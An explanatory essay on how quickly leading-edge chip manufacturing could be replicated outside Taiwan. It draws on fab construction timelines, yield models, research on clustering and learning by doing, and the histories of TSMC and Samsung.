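# How fast leading-edge chip manufacturing can be replicated outside Taiwan

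## What has to be replicated, and what "replicated" can mean

A logic chip is a piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors, the switches a computer uses to calculate. Factories that make chips are called fabs, and each generation of the manufacturing process is called a node. Nodes are labelled in nanometres, though the number no longer measures any feature on the chip. In late 2026 the leading edge, meaning the most advanced processes in volume production, is the 3 nm and 2 nm nodes. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabs in Taiwan handle most of that production and make most of the processors that train and run large AI systems.

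China claims Taiwan as its territory, so a war or blockade could cut everyone else off from the island's chips. China has a further reason to make its own chips, because the United States and its allies restrict which advanced chips and chipmaking machines Chinese firms may buy. The United States, Japan, the European Union and China are all paying for fabs at home. How many years they need depends on what counts as success, and people who argue about the timeline often define success differently.

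### One chip, from design to package

The American company Nvidia, which is introducing its Rubin generation of processors in 2026, designs chips but owns no fab. Its engineers describe in code what a chip should do, and design software turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires. Three suppliers (Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens's Mentor Graphics) held about 70% of the market for that software in 2022, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), an industry survey on the website of Taiwan's representative office. American firms took about 92% of the 2025 revenue of the ten largest chip design firms, and Nvidia alone took 57%.

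The layout goes to TSMC as a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. One machine deposits a thin film on a wafer, a polished silicon disc 30 cm across, and another spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, over the film. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, a developer washes part of the resist away, and an etching machine removes the film where the resist is gone. In some rounds an implanter also drives foreign atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. These steps repeat for the next layer, which has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Many layers of copper wiring follow the transistors, with polishing in between to keep the surface flat. Each wafer takes roughly three months to go through this process.

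Most layers need only deep ultraviolet light (DUV), but the finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which has a much shorter wavelength. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* confirms that ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. That makes EUV lithography a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny it to others. It is the best-known chokepoint, but there are others. Tokyo Electron of Japan sold 91% of the machines that coat and develop the resist in 2025, according to the investor-research firm Envalith, and a handful of Japanese chemical makers have a near-monopoly in EUV photoresist. American firms are strong in deposition, etching and process control, which is the measurement and inspection done throughout production. *Taiwan at the Core* reports that, among the ten largest equipment makers in the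 third quarter of 2025, American firms earned 43.7% of revenue, Dutch firms 27.7%, Japanese firms 24.1% and the one Chinese firm, Naura, 4.4%.

TSMC's position has grown stronger while governments have been paying for alternatives. Its share of world foundry revenue (a foundry makes chips to other firms' designs) was 60.1% in early 2023. In the second quarter of 2026 it reached a record 72.5%, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce data reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The 72.5% figure covers old nodes as well as new ones and includes TSMC's fabs abroad. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) forecasts a TSMC share of only 44% for 2026 because it covers a wider market.

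Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* attributes the vast majority of the world's 3 nm capacity to TSMC. But Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on sale in the first quarter of 2026, before any device with a TSMC 2 nm chip, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Much of Taiwan's lead is in volume production, which is a separate accomplishment from introducing a node early.

Shares by country are harder to find than shares by company. TrendForce expects Taiwan to still have most of the world's advanced capacity in 2030, even with the new American fabs. It put Taiwan's share at 71% in 2021 and expects 58% in 2030, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. The trade publication SemiMedia reports another TrendForce estimate, which gives the United States about 28% by then.

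Probes test each chip on the wafer, a saw cuts the chips apart, and the working ones go on to advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one dense unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS, sets the processor chips beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin silicon layer full of wiring. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. The memory comes mostly from South Korea. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the HBM market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). After final tests, the package is ready for a server.

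AI chips depend heavily on these later steps. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. They took 80 to 85% of CoWoS output once TSMC had expanded it, and nearly all HBM in the second half of 2025. A country that wanted only to secure its supply of AI chips would therefore have to replace a modest amount of logic capacity and a great deal of packaging and memory capacity. AI chips' share of advanced logic wafers is likely to rise as Rubin and its rivals move to 3 nm, and TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) already describes both 3 nm wafers and CoWoS as scarce.

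### Four different achievements

The least demanding form of replication is a transplant, in which an established producer builds a plant in a new country, as TSMC has done in Arizona. The firm already has the process, the customers and experienced engineers it can send over. It needs a building, machines, a local workforce and time to bring the plant up to the standard of its plants at home. The natural measure is the node lag, the number of years between volume production of a node in Taiwan and at the new site. A transplant can still rely on Taiwan for packaging, spare parts and research on the next node.

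An entrant is a firm new to the leading edge that can buy foreign machines and license foreign technology. The clearest example is Rapidus, which Japanese companies founded in 2022 with government backing. Rapidus can buy the same ASML machines that TSMC uses, but it has to gain the years of practice in running them together itself. It also has to persuade designers to trust an untried supplier with their most valuable products. Together, these may well take longer than construction.

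A full local cluster also includes chemical plants, parts makers, packaging houses, the technicians who maintain the machines, and the laboratories that develop the next process. Nobody can give an opening date for a cluster, and a transplant doesn't have to grow into one. TSMC could run fabs in Arizona for decades and still develop every new node in Taiwan.

Indigenisation means making the product, and the tools behind it, without foreign supply. This is China's aim, and the technology that takes longest to master determines when it is achieved. For illustration, if a country needed five years to master etching, ten for photoresist and twenty for the lithography machine, it would have no leading-edge chips of its own for twenty years. A Chinese fab that makes advanced chips on Dutch and American machines has indigenised only the running of the fab.

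Each of the four has its own timeline, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the others. For example, an on-time opening in Arizona is little help in predicting when China will have an EUV machine. National statistics are also confusing because some go by where companies are headquartered and others by where factories are located. American firms made 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), written for the industry's trade association. But the United States had only about 10% of the world's capacity for fabricating wafers of all kinds in 2022, according to Boston Consulting Group figures reproduced in *Taiwan at the Core*.

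Scale also matters for all four. Zeng gives TSMC's target for 3 nm alone as 165,000 wafers a month. A new fab that could process 30,000 wafers a month would be large anywhere, but it would replace less than a fifth of that.

### From permit to production

A fab project passes through the same stages whichever of these it is meant to serve. The first is design and permitting, with permits needed for such things as water, power, emissions and hazardous chemicals. Contractors then put up the building and its cleanroom. Tool move-in is the date when production machines, which take most of the money, begin to arrive in the finished building. In a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering firm that builds chip plants, put the cost of a new fab at more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the facility. Such a fab can hold 2,000 machines, each with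 about 50 connections for utilities such as power, gases and water.

The next step is qualification, in which engineers run test wafers through each machine and then through the whole sequence until the results meet the specification. Customers also check that the chips last. During the ramp that follows, the fab raises its output and its yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) to the planned levels.

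*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the broadest data on how long the early stages take. It covers about 635 fabs built on new sites around the world between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. In the United States the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. In the 2010s, Taiwan averaged 642 days and China averaged 675 across 95 projects.

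Exyte's figures look quite different, at 19 months for Taiwan and 38 for the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* sets them out by stage.

| Region | VerWey: construction start to production, 1990–2020 | Exyte: permits, design and construction | Exyte: construction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | – | – |
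| Taiwan | 654 days (21 months) | 19 months | 13 months |
| Europe (with the Middle East in the first column) | 690 days (23 months) | 34 months | 24 months |
| China | 701 days (23 months) | – | – |
| Americas (United States only for Exyte) | 736 days (24 months) | 38 months | 24 months |
| Southeast Asia (Singapore and Malaysia for Exyte) | 781 days (26 months) | 23 months | 16 months |

Exyte counts from the start of permits and design until the fab can begin to process wafers, while VerWey counts from the start of construction until actual production. The similar totals for Taiwan are therefore a coincidence. Without permits and design, Exyte's figures are 13 months for Taiwan and 24 for the United States, compared with about 21 and 30 in VerWey's data for the 2010s. The difference of six to eight months may be roughly the time it takes to install and qualify the first machines. This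 is a guess because VerWey averages fabs of every size and type, while Exyte gives a builder's round numbers for big modern ones.

VerWey blames American permitting for part of the delay, but the 918 days are weak evidence for that because they exclude everything before construction starts. Permits could have lengthened them only by holding up work already under way. Exyte attributes 8 months of the 19-month gap between Taiwan and the United States to the period before construction and 11 to construction itself, so faster permits would close less than half of the gap.

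The rest comes from how people build. Crews in Taiwan work around the clock and are used to the job. Blaschitz said that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing contains because the builders do not need it. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, the United States had gone more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction when its current boom began, and few of its builders had experience with it.

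### Yield, and why a finished fab may make few AI chips

None of these figures covers the ramp, and for AI chips the ramp can matter more than the building. A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin a chip. Let D be the number of such fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer and A the area of the chip. The average chip then has A × D defects. If the defects fall at random and independently of one another, the chance that a chip has none at all is

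Y = exp(−A × D),

and Y is the yield.

An AI processor can have an area of about 8 cm², which is close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. For a chip of this size, a fab with 0.1 defects per cm² would have a yield of exp(−0.8), or about 45%, and a fab with 0.3 would have a yield of exp(−2.4), or about 9%. A 30 cm wafer has room for some 65 of these chips, so the first fab would get about 29 good ones from each wafer and the second about 6. The first would therefore supply about five times as many AI chips as the second, even if both had the same building, machines and number of wafers going in.

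Defects reduce yield much less for small chips. For a 1 cm² phone processor, the same two defect densities give yields of 90% and 74%. A fab with 0.3 defects per cm² could truthfully announce volume production at an advanced node and earn money from phone chips, yet be nearly useless as a source of AI processors.

The formula underestimates the yield of large chips. Defects tend to cluster, so some chips have several and others have none. Designers also include spare circuits so that they can switch off a faulty block and still sell the chip. Both effects raise the 9% more than the 45%, which narrows the gap, but a fab with three times the defects still has a much lower yield.

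Packaging then lowers the yield further. A Rubin package holds two processor chips and eight stacks of memory. If each of the ten joins succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of packages work. At 97%, about 74% work, and each failure can mean discarding good chips along with the bad join.

Engineers reduce defect density by finding a flaw, tracing it to a machine or a step, changing something and checking the next wafers. Inspection during production catches many problems early, but some show up only when a finished chip fails its test, three months after the wafer went in. An established producer that opens a second site can start from settings that already work at the first. An entrant has to find its own, and it gets about four rounds of correction a year for faults that show up only in the final test.

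## Why industries cluster, and how hard clusters are to move

Many industries stay for generations in places where land and labour cost more than elsewhere. Economists explain this mainly by agglomeration economies, the gains firms get from being near one another. When a chipmaker builds abroad, the new plant lacks some of these gains. Reproducing a cluster is harder than reproducing a factory to the extent that the gains are large and slow to develop there.

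### What firms gain from their neighbours

The English economist Alfred Marshall described three such gains more than a century ago. The most tangible is that firms close to their suppliers and customers spend less on moving goods. *What Causes Industry Agglomeration?* (Ellison, Glaeser and Kerr, 2010) gives the example of sugar, which was refined in New York in the nineteenth century because refined crystals would have stuck together in a hot hull on the voyage from the tropics. Chips are much easier to ship. A finished wafer weighs about 130 grams and sells for thousands of dollars, so air freight adds little to its cost. Having suppliers nearby mostly saves a fab time. When a machine stops, the fab needs a technician and the spare part within the hour. A cluster makes this easier because ten fabs have enough work for a specialist in, say, vacuum pumps, when a single fab may not.

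Firms in a cluster also share a pool of workers. In most cities, an engineer who knows how to tune an etching machine has one possible employer or none. In a city with many fabs, the engineer can change jobs without moving, and a fab that is expanding can hire from one that is cutting back. This makes it safer for people to learn a narrow skill and cheaper for firms to find someone who has it.

The remaining gain from clustering is the spread of ideas, which Marshall described as being "in the air" in such places. In chipmaking, ideas spread mostly through people. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, recount the Silicon Valley lore that engineers spread production experience when they meet informally and change employers. Engineers in Japan changed firms less often, but the government-owned telephone company NTT passed memory-chip designs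 and production methods to several Japanese manufacturers in the 1970s and early 1980s. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that documents do not capture it and people pass it on by working together.

It is hard to tell which of the three matters most, since each predicts that plants in the same industry will sit close together. Ellison and colleagues got around this by looking at pairs of different industries. Some pairs trade with each other but hire different kinds of workers, while others hire the same workers and never trade. Whichever similarity best predicts which industries are neighbours is probably the one that draws firms together. The study covers 7,381 pairs of American manufacturing industries and measures how close the two industries in a pair are by

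γ = Σ (sᵢ − x)(sⱼ − x) / (1 − Σ x²),

where the sums run over areas, sᵢ and sⱼ are the shares of each industry's jobs in an area, and x is the area's share of manufacturing jobs in general. The index is positive if both industries are over-represented in the same areas. It averages about zero, with a high of 0.207 for cotton weaving and yarn mills and a low of −0.065 for guided missiles and railway equipment.

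Trade between suppliers and customers had the strongest effect on clustering, followed closely by similar labour needs. Shared ideas had a weaker effect. Natural advantages, such as a coast or cheap energy, mattered more than any one of Marshall's three mechanisms but less than all three together. Industries might trade because they are near each other, so Ellison and colleagues repeated the analysis with British industries and with American plants that were not near the other industry. The results for suppliers and labour held up.

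For chips, the finding that all three mechanisms matter is probably more reliable than their ranking. The study measured the flow of ideas with patent citations and research spending, which largely miss tacit knowledge. Its data are also from 1987 and cover industries as different as carpets and missiles.

Steven Klepper proposed a rival account in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (2010), which compares Silicon Valley with Detroit. He argued that clusters grow because employees leave successful firms to start their own near where they already live, using what they have learned. Former Fairchild Semiconductor employees founded both Intel and AMD, for example. The best firms produce the most spinoffs and the most successful ones, so a region that happens to have one early leader can end up with much of the industry, even if proximity makes nobody more productive. In Detroit, spinoffs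 from leading local carmakers did unusually well, while other carmakers there did no better than those elsewhere.

The two accounts suggest different policies, though each partly fits Taiwan's own cluster. If Marshall is right, a government should bring in many related firms at once, because each makes the others more productive. If Klepper is right, it should attract one excellent firm and make it easy for that firm's employees to leave. That route is slow, because engineers on loan from the home country run a foreign firm's new plant at first, and it may be ten years before local staff are senior enough to start their own firms.

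### Why a better location can stay empty

Agglomeration economies can keep an industry in a place that is no longer the best one for it. Suppose twenty firms share a location, and each earns $10 million a year more for every other firm there, or $190 million in total. A new location would save each firm $50 million a year, but no firms are there yet. A firm that moved alone would save $50 million a year but lose $190 million, leaving it $140 million a year worse off.

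If sixteen firms move together, each gets $150 million in benefits from its fifteen neighbours and saves $50 million. The total, $200 million, is $10 million more than before. If all twenty move, each is $50 million better off. Every firm would prefer the whole industry to move, but none has a reason to move first.

A smaller group can start the move if somebody covers its losses. Once eight firms have gone, a ninth would get $130 million from joining them and $110 million from staying with its eleven remaining neighbours, so it goes too, and each departure makes moving more attractive to the rest. If only six have gone, a seventh would get $110 million from moving and $130 million from staying, so nobody follows and the six return when their subsidy ends. A programme that is slightly too small can therefore have almost no lasting effect.

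The same arithmetic would keep the industry in the new location. If the $50 million saving disappeared after all twenty firms had moved, a firm that went back alone would lose $190 million and gain nothing. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an industry's location depends on its history as well as on present costs. The cost of moving strengthens the effect. If each firm had to spend $500 million on a new plant, a saving of $50 million a year would take ten years to repay it, even if every firm moved at once.

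Unlike the firms in the example, chipmaking firms are very unequal in size. TSMC buys so much that it can move part of the cluster by itself, because suppliers know the orders will be there. Some suppliers have followed it to Phoenix. TSMC can also keep most of the cluster in Taiwan by staying there.

Testing for path dependence requires a place that lost an industry for reasons unrelated to business and later became suitable for it again. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, found one in divided Germany. Berlin was the country's air hub before the Second World War, with 30.8% of passengers in 1937 against 9.5% for Frankfurt. After the war, West Berlin was surrounded by East Germany. By 1988 it had 8.4% of West German passengers, and Frankfurt had 36.5%. Germany reunified in 1990 and the government began to move back to Berlin, but the hub stayed in Frankfurt.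 Over the following years, Berlin's share fell slightly and Frankfurt's rose slightly.

Redding and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that Frankfurt is the hub simply because it became the better location. In every other European country they examined, the hub was in the largest city both before the war and in the 2000s. Frankfurt's position relative to the world's destinations doesn't explain its traffic either. Its lead comes entirely from passengers who change planes there, which they do because it is already the hub. They also estimate that moving the hub to another German city would change profits by only a small amount compared with the cost of building a new hub.

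An air hub is close to an ideal case for path dependence, because each connection makes the others more valuable and construction costs can't be recovered. Other evidence points the opposite way. Davis and Weinstein (2002) found that Japanese cities returned to their pre-war growth within 20 years of the Allied bombing, and their later work found that particular industries also returned to their old cities. Roads, property rights and surviving buildings may have drawn people back, and people may also have expected the disruption to end. By contrast, fewer than 10% of West Germans polled in the 1980s expected reunification in their lifetime, so airlines had little reason to wait for Berlin.

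This suggests, though it can't prove, that a year's interruption in Taiwan might not shift the industry permanently, however much damage it did. An interruption that customers expected to last probably would shift it permanently.

### What happens around a large new plant

Governments that subsidise fabs hope the fabs will make nearby firms more productive. Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti tested this for American manufacturing in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (2010). They compared counties that had won a large new plant with counties the company had seriously considered but rejected. After five years, plants already in the winning counties were about 12% more productive than plants in the losing ones. The effect was larger for plants that used similar workers and technology to the new plant. Wages also rose, which offset some of the benefit.

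A 12% gain is large, but it is an average over very different cases. It also measures how much existing plants gain when a new one opens, and a county with no chip industry has few plants that use similar workers and technology. The first leading-edge fab in a region may therefore benefit its neighbours less than average, and the third or fourth may benefit them more.

Kline and Moretti's *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (2014) examines how long such gains last. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency created in 1933, built dams and roads and supplied cheap electricity in one of the poorest parts of the United States. Federal transfers had largely ended by 1960. The region's gains in farm employment then faded, but its manufacturing employment kept growing faster than in comparable places for decades. This is what the relocation example predicts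 for a big enough push. Kline and Moretti also estimate that other regions lost about as much from agglomeration as the Tennessee Valley gained. Those losses would matter little to a government that wants fabs at home for security, since its aim is to move production.

### Learning by doing

Chipmakers also get better at making a chip by making it. In the usual formula, the cost of a unit is

c = c₁ × E^(−b),

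where E is experience, measured by everything made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of experience cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which is the learning rate. If b is 0.32, the rate is 20%, so a chip that cost $100 at first costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten. In chipmaking most of the fall comes from yield. Irwin and Klenow note that as much as 90% of early output can be faulty, and that experience can bring this below 10%.

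For years the industry's standard figure was 28% per doubling, which goes back to price data for 1964–75 in a bank's newsletter. Irwin and Klenow had much better data, with quarterly shipments by 32 firms across seven generations of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, from 1974 to 1992. They had no figures for costs, so they inferred them from market shares. In their model, firms that compete on quantity satisfy

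p × (1 + s/η) = c,

where p is the price, s the firm's market share and η the elasticity of demand, which they took to be −1.8. A firm with 18% of the market would have a cost equal to 90% of the price, and a firm with 9% would have a cost of 95%. The cost here already allows for what the firm expects to save later by producing more now.

They then estimated how much firms learn from each other's output. They defined a firm's experience as its own past output, plus a fraction of what other firms in its country had made and a separate fraction of what foreign firms had made. The estimated fractions averaged 0.28 for domestic rivals and 0.32 for foreign ones, with a learning rate of about 20%. So a firm learned over three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one a rival made, and the rival's country made no clear difference.

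A rough calculation shows how much these fractions matter. Suppose a leader has made 165,000 wafers a month (TSMC's target rate for 3 nm) for three years, and an entrant has made 30,000 a month for one year. The leader has 16.5 times the entrant's experience. With a 20% learning rate and no spillovers, the entrant's cost per chip would be about 2.5 times the leader's. If each of the leader's wafers counts as 0.3 of a wafer for the entrant, the entrant's cost would be only about 40% higher than the leader's.

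The finding about borders is hard to reconcile with Marshall's idea that knowledge is in the local air, which implies that firms should learn more from rivals at home. However, countries are much bigger than clusters, and Irwin and Klenow could not tell from their data whether two firms in Silicon Valley learned more from each other than from one in Texas, or how the knowledge travelled. Their figures for single generations of chips are also shaky. When they allowed costs to fall with time as well as with output, the learning rate for one-megabit chips dropped from 18% to 1% and the rate for four-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%, although the average hardly changed.

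Experience with one generation of chips helped substantially with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry went from 16K to 64K memory, seven firms entered without production experience and five left. If that held for logic chips, entrants would start each new node on fairly even terms with incumbents. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber 1998), which studied another type of memory called EPROM, also found that firms learn mostly from their own output and that a rival's nationality matters little, but it found that learning carried over widely between generations. This disagreement is among the most important in the literature for an entrant such as Rapidus, which is starting at 2 nm without having made earlier nodes.

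There is also some doubt about whether experience belongs to the firm or to the plant. Irwin and Klenow had no data on individual plants, but they quote IBM engineers who compared yields between Sindelfingen in Germany and Burlington in Vermont, shared every improvement, and raised yields at both. They also quote a study of Japanese chipmakers, which found that learning transferred only partly between plants. Hatch and Mowery reach a similar conclusion in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998). Some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it, so a transfer loses part of the knowledge.

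Hatch and Mowery also found that yields improve because engineers work at improving them, not as a by-product of volume. An entrant therefore can't gain experience just by running more wafers, because it also needs people who can interpret the results.

### A newer estimate, revised twice

Memory chips of the 1980s are a poor guide to modern logic chips because the firms that designed them also made them, whereas today's foundries make chips for hundreds of designers. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to foundries, using a survey of the prices that chip designers paid for wafers. They found surprisingly little learning and said the result warranted scepticism. The estimate rose sharply in a 2025 talk, *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, then fell in the revised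 paper (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026).

| Version | Learning only from the same technology at the same supplier | Adding the supplier's other technologies | Adding foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (prices for 2004–2015) | 3.4% | 4.7% | about 8% |
| 2025 (prices for 2004–2019) | 10% | 12% | 44% |
| 2026 (prices for 2004–2019) | 4.5% | 12.4% | 22.3% |

The 2026 figure is close to Irwin and Klenow's, which is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate has gone from 8% to 44% to 22% in two years, so it depends heavily on how the model is set up. In all three versions, learning looks much faster once the model includes foreign experience, because of how prices moved. When Taiwan and Japan introduced a technology, their prices started high and fell quickly. Chinese suppliers entered later at a lower price, which then fell slowly. Judged only by their own output, they would seem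 to have learned little, but earlier learning from Taiwan and Japan would explain the low starting price.

A low starting price could have other explanations, such as government subsidies in the early years of production. Goldberg and colleagues say they cannot rule this out for China, although latecomers elsewhere show the same pattern. Their model also treats each country as having one supplier, so it can't compare learning from domestic rivals with learning from foreign ones. Some of what the model counts as learning may instead come from better machines made by ASML and other toolmakers.

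In the 2026 version, a supplier learns about as much from one of its own wafers as from seven foreign ones, compared with about three in the memory study. At that ratio, the entrant in the earlier calculation would have costs about 80% above the leader's, even without counting what the leader learned on older nodes. Foreign experience is still valuable in total because there is so much of it.

However, companies and governments can withhold that experience. Goldberg and colleagues think it spreads through licences, investments, hired engineers, and the designers and toolmakers that work with several foundries, all of which depend on someone being willing to do business. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

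### What should move quickly, and what slowly

These findings are more useful for predicting the order of events than their dates. An established producer should be able to run a process abroad fairly soon after running it at home, because most of the experience belongs to the firm and its engineers can take it with them. Later fabs on the same site should ramp up production faster than the first, since the local builders and technicians will already have experience. If a fab abroad still had clearly lower yields than its sister plant in Taiwan several years after opening, despite using the same machines and process, that would suggest the knowledge belongs to the place rather than the company. Building fabs abroad would then be a much slower way to replicate leading-edge manufacturing than it appears.

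Whether suppliers follow a fab abroad should depend on what they sell. Firms that maintain machines, clean parts or deliver bulky and hazardous chemicals have good reason to be near a large fab once it gives them enough work. Makers of masks, photoresist and lithography machines can ship their products and stay where they are. TSMC could take its advanced packaging methods abroad much as it takes a chip process, but chips are so light that packaging them beside the fab saves little. Without pressure from customers or governments, packaging could stay in Taiwan long after the fabs have spread.

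An entrant should take considerably longer than a transplant, because it has produced little itself and learns only a third or a seventh as much from other firms' output as from its own. Licences and experienced recruits should shorten the delay. If an entrant matched Taiwanese yields on large chips within a year or so of starting production, experience would matter less than these studies estimate.

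TSMC's development of new nodes should be among the last activities to leave Taiwan. Its researchers, pilot lines and suppliers' engineers are like the twenty firms in the relocation example, where no firm gains by moving first. If TSMC decided to develop a node mainly in Arizona while most of them stayed in Taiwan, that would be strong evidence against path dependence. If subsidized fabs closed or stopped upgrading soon after the money ended, it would mean either that the subsidies were too small or that the gains from clustering are weaker in chipmaking than they were in the Tennessee Valley.

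Indigenisation should be slowest, because the country has to build its own suppliers as well as fabs while other countries try to cut off its access to the foreign experience that every earlier latecomer used. The restrictions on China make this testable. If Chinese firms progressed as quickly without foreign machines, licences and engineers as they did with them, the spillovers that Goldberg and colleagues estimate would be less important than they seem.

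## How Taiwan and South Korea reached the leading edge

In the early 1970s, Taiwan and South Korea had factories that assembled electronics for foreign companies, but neither could make an advanced chip. Samsung became the largest maker of memory chips in 1993, and TSMC took the lead in logic in 2018. Both started with foreign machines and licensed technology, so their histories are among the best evidence of how long a new entrant needs to reach the leading edge. But both succeeded, while other well-funded projects with similar help failed.

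### Taiwan's 24 years to parity

Taiwan's government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to bring better technology to its electronics firms. ITRI considered 14 foreign chipmakers and chose the American company RCA, which was strong in low-power circuits. ITRI and RCA signed a licence on 5 March 1976 as part of a $10 million project, and 19 engineers went to RCA for training the next month, according to the IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) recounts that some officials and Chinese-American engineers thought the government should encourage innovation and stay out of manufacturing. ITRI instead asked RCA for everything it needed to run a factory and built one to sell chips on the world market.

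The trainees studied design in New Jersey, manufacturing in Ohio, quality control in California and equipment in Florida, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*. Robert Tsao, who later ran the chipmaker UMC, learned production planning. In an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011), Tsao recalled that RCA would guarantee yields only if ITRI bought the same machines RCA used, but Taiwanese law required open bidding. He got around the law and spent almost a year under investigation for it.

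ITRI's factory opened in 1977 and within six months had a yield of 70%, compared with 50% at RCA's own plants. Tsao attributed this to newer machines and overqualified engineers, some with Princeton doctorates. The process was also easy for its time. It made watch chips with 7.5-micrometre (7,500 nm) features, when advanced computers needed 3 micrometres. The yields show that a good team can quickly master a mature process if somebody teaches them, but keeping up with the leaders is much harder.

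ITRI spun off UMC in 1980. UMC began production in April 1982 at 5 micrometres, when the industry had reached 2.5. A boom in telephone exports made it profitable in 1983, but the boom ended that September and left the fab with nothing to make for almost half a year. Tsao concluded that a fab was safer making chips for many companies than relying on a few products of its own, and says he proposed such a foundry in 1984. Asterisk credits the idea to Morris Chang, a Texas Instruments veteran who became ITRI's president and founded TSMC.

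TSMC started production in 1987. It had $48 million at first and $282 million after two more funding rounds in 1988, according to James's *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane*. The Dutch company Philips took 27.5% and supplied technology, patents and orders, according to the trade site SemiWiki. According to Tsao, a rival, ITRI provided TSMC with 500 to 600 trained people and a plant that had taken $100 million and five years to build. So TSMC's quick first product followed 11 years of preparation. Even then, TSMC was about two generations behind the best producers, according to the design-software company Cadence.

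Engineers returning from America brought much of the expertise that closed this gap. The government opened Hsinchu Science Park in 1980, close to ITRI and two technical universities, with housing and a bilingual school to attract returning families. ITRI aimed to lose 15% of its staff each year, and by the late 1990s about 40% of managers at the park's companies had worked at ITRI. This resembles Klepper's account of clusters growing through spinoffs, except that the parent was a state laboratory. Companies also competed for engineers by paying them in shares, a practice Tsao introduced at UMC in 1985.

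One of those who returned was Shang-Yi Chiang, who became TSMC's head of research in 1997 after almost 30 years in the United States. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), he says the shares TSMC offered him were worth more than all the salary he could expect to earn at Hewlett-Packard before he turned 65. When he arrived, TSMC's 120 researchers had very little experience. One chose transistor settings that met the specification without checking whether a slight deviation would ruin the chip. TSMC still lacked this kind of tacit knowledge ten years after it started, and it gained some by hiring Chiang.

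Chiang's engineers worked three shifts so that test wafers kept moving at night. Developing a node took about six rounds of testing and correction. American competitors told Chiang that they needed two years per node, while TSMC needed one to one and a half. A firm that starts two nodes behind competitors who take two years per node is four years behind. If it needs one and a half years per node, it catches up after eight nodes, or 12 years. TSMC took about 13, though the close match is partly luck because Chiang was describing only the end of that period.

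James judges that TSMC was roughly level with the leading manufacturers at 180 nm, around 2000. At 130 nm, chipmakers were switching from aluminium to copper wiring and needed a new insulator between the wires. IBM chose one that engineers spread over a spinning wafer, but TSMC had just had trouble with a similar material, so Chiang picked a different type. IBM's material failed, and in 2003 TSMC became the first company to ship chips in volume with copper wiring and the new kind of insulator. Intel was ahead again at 90 nm a year later.

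TSMC has held the lead in volume production since 7 nm in 2018, when Intel was years late with its rival process. AMD moved its 7 nm products to TSMC that August and called the process "industry-leading" in a statement quoted by SemiWiki.

### Samsung's shorter route through memory

Samsung already made simple chips for its own products when it decided in 1983 to start making DRAM memory. A state research institute had told the government that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, an income of more than $10,000 a head and a home market for over half its output. Only Japan met these conditions in East Asia, according to Shin (2015) in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*. Samsung went ahead anyway, licensing designs from Micron and process technology from Sharp of Japan, according to Okuyama (2014) in *半導体の歴史*, a Japanese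 history of the industry. It released its first commercial DRAM in 1984.

Several years of losses followed. Japanese producers allegedly cut prices to drive the newcomers out, and Samsung recovered its accumulated losses only when demand surged in 1987, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Chip Talk] The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success*. Samsung also benefited from a trade dispute between the United States and Japan. Their 1986 agreement effectively set a minimum price for DRAM, and the price of one major type rose slightly over the next three years, although it would normally have fallen. Korean chipmakers invested more than half of their sales revenue during the 1980s.

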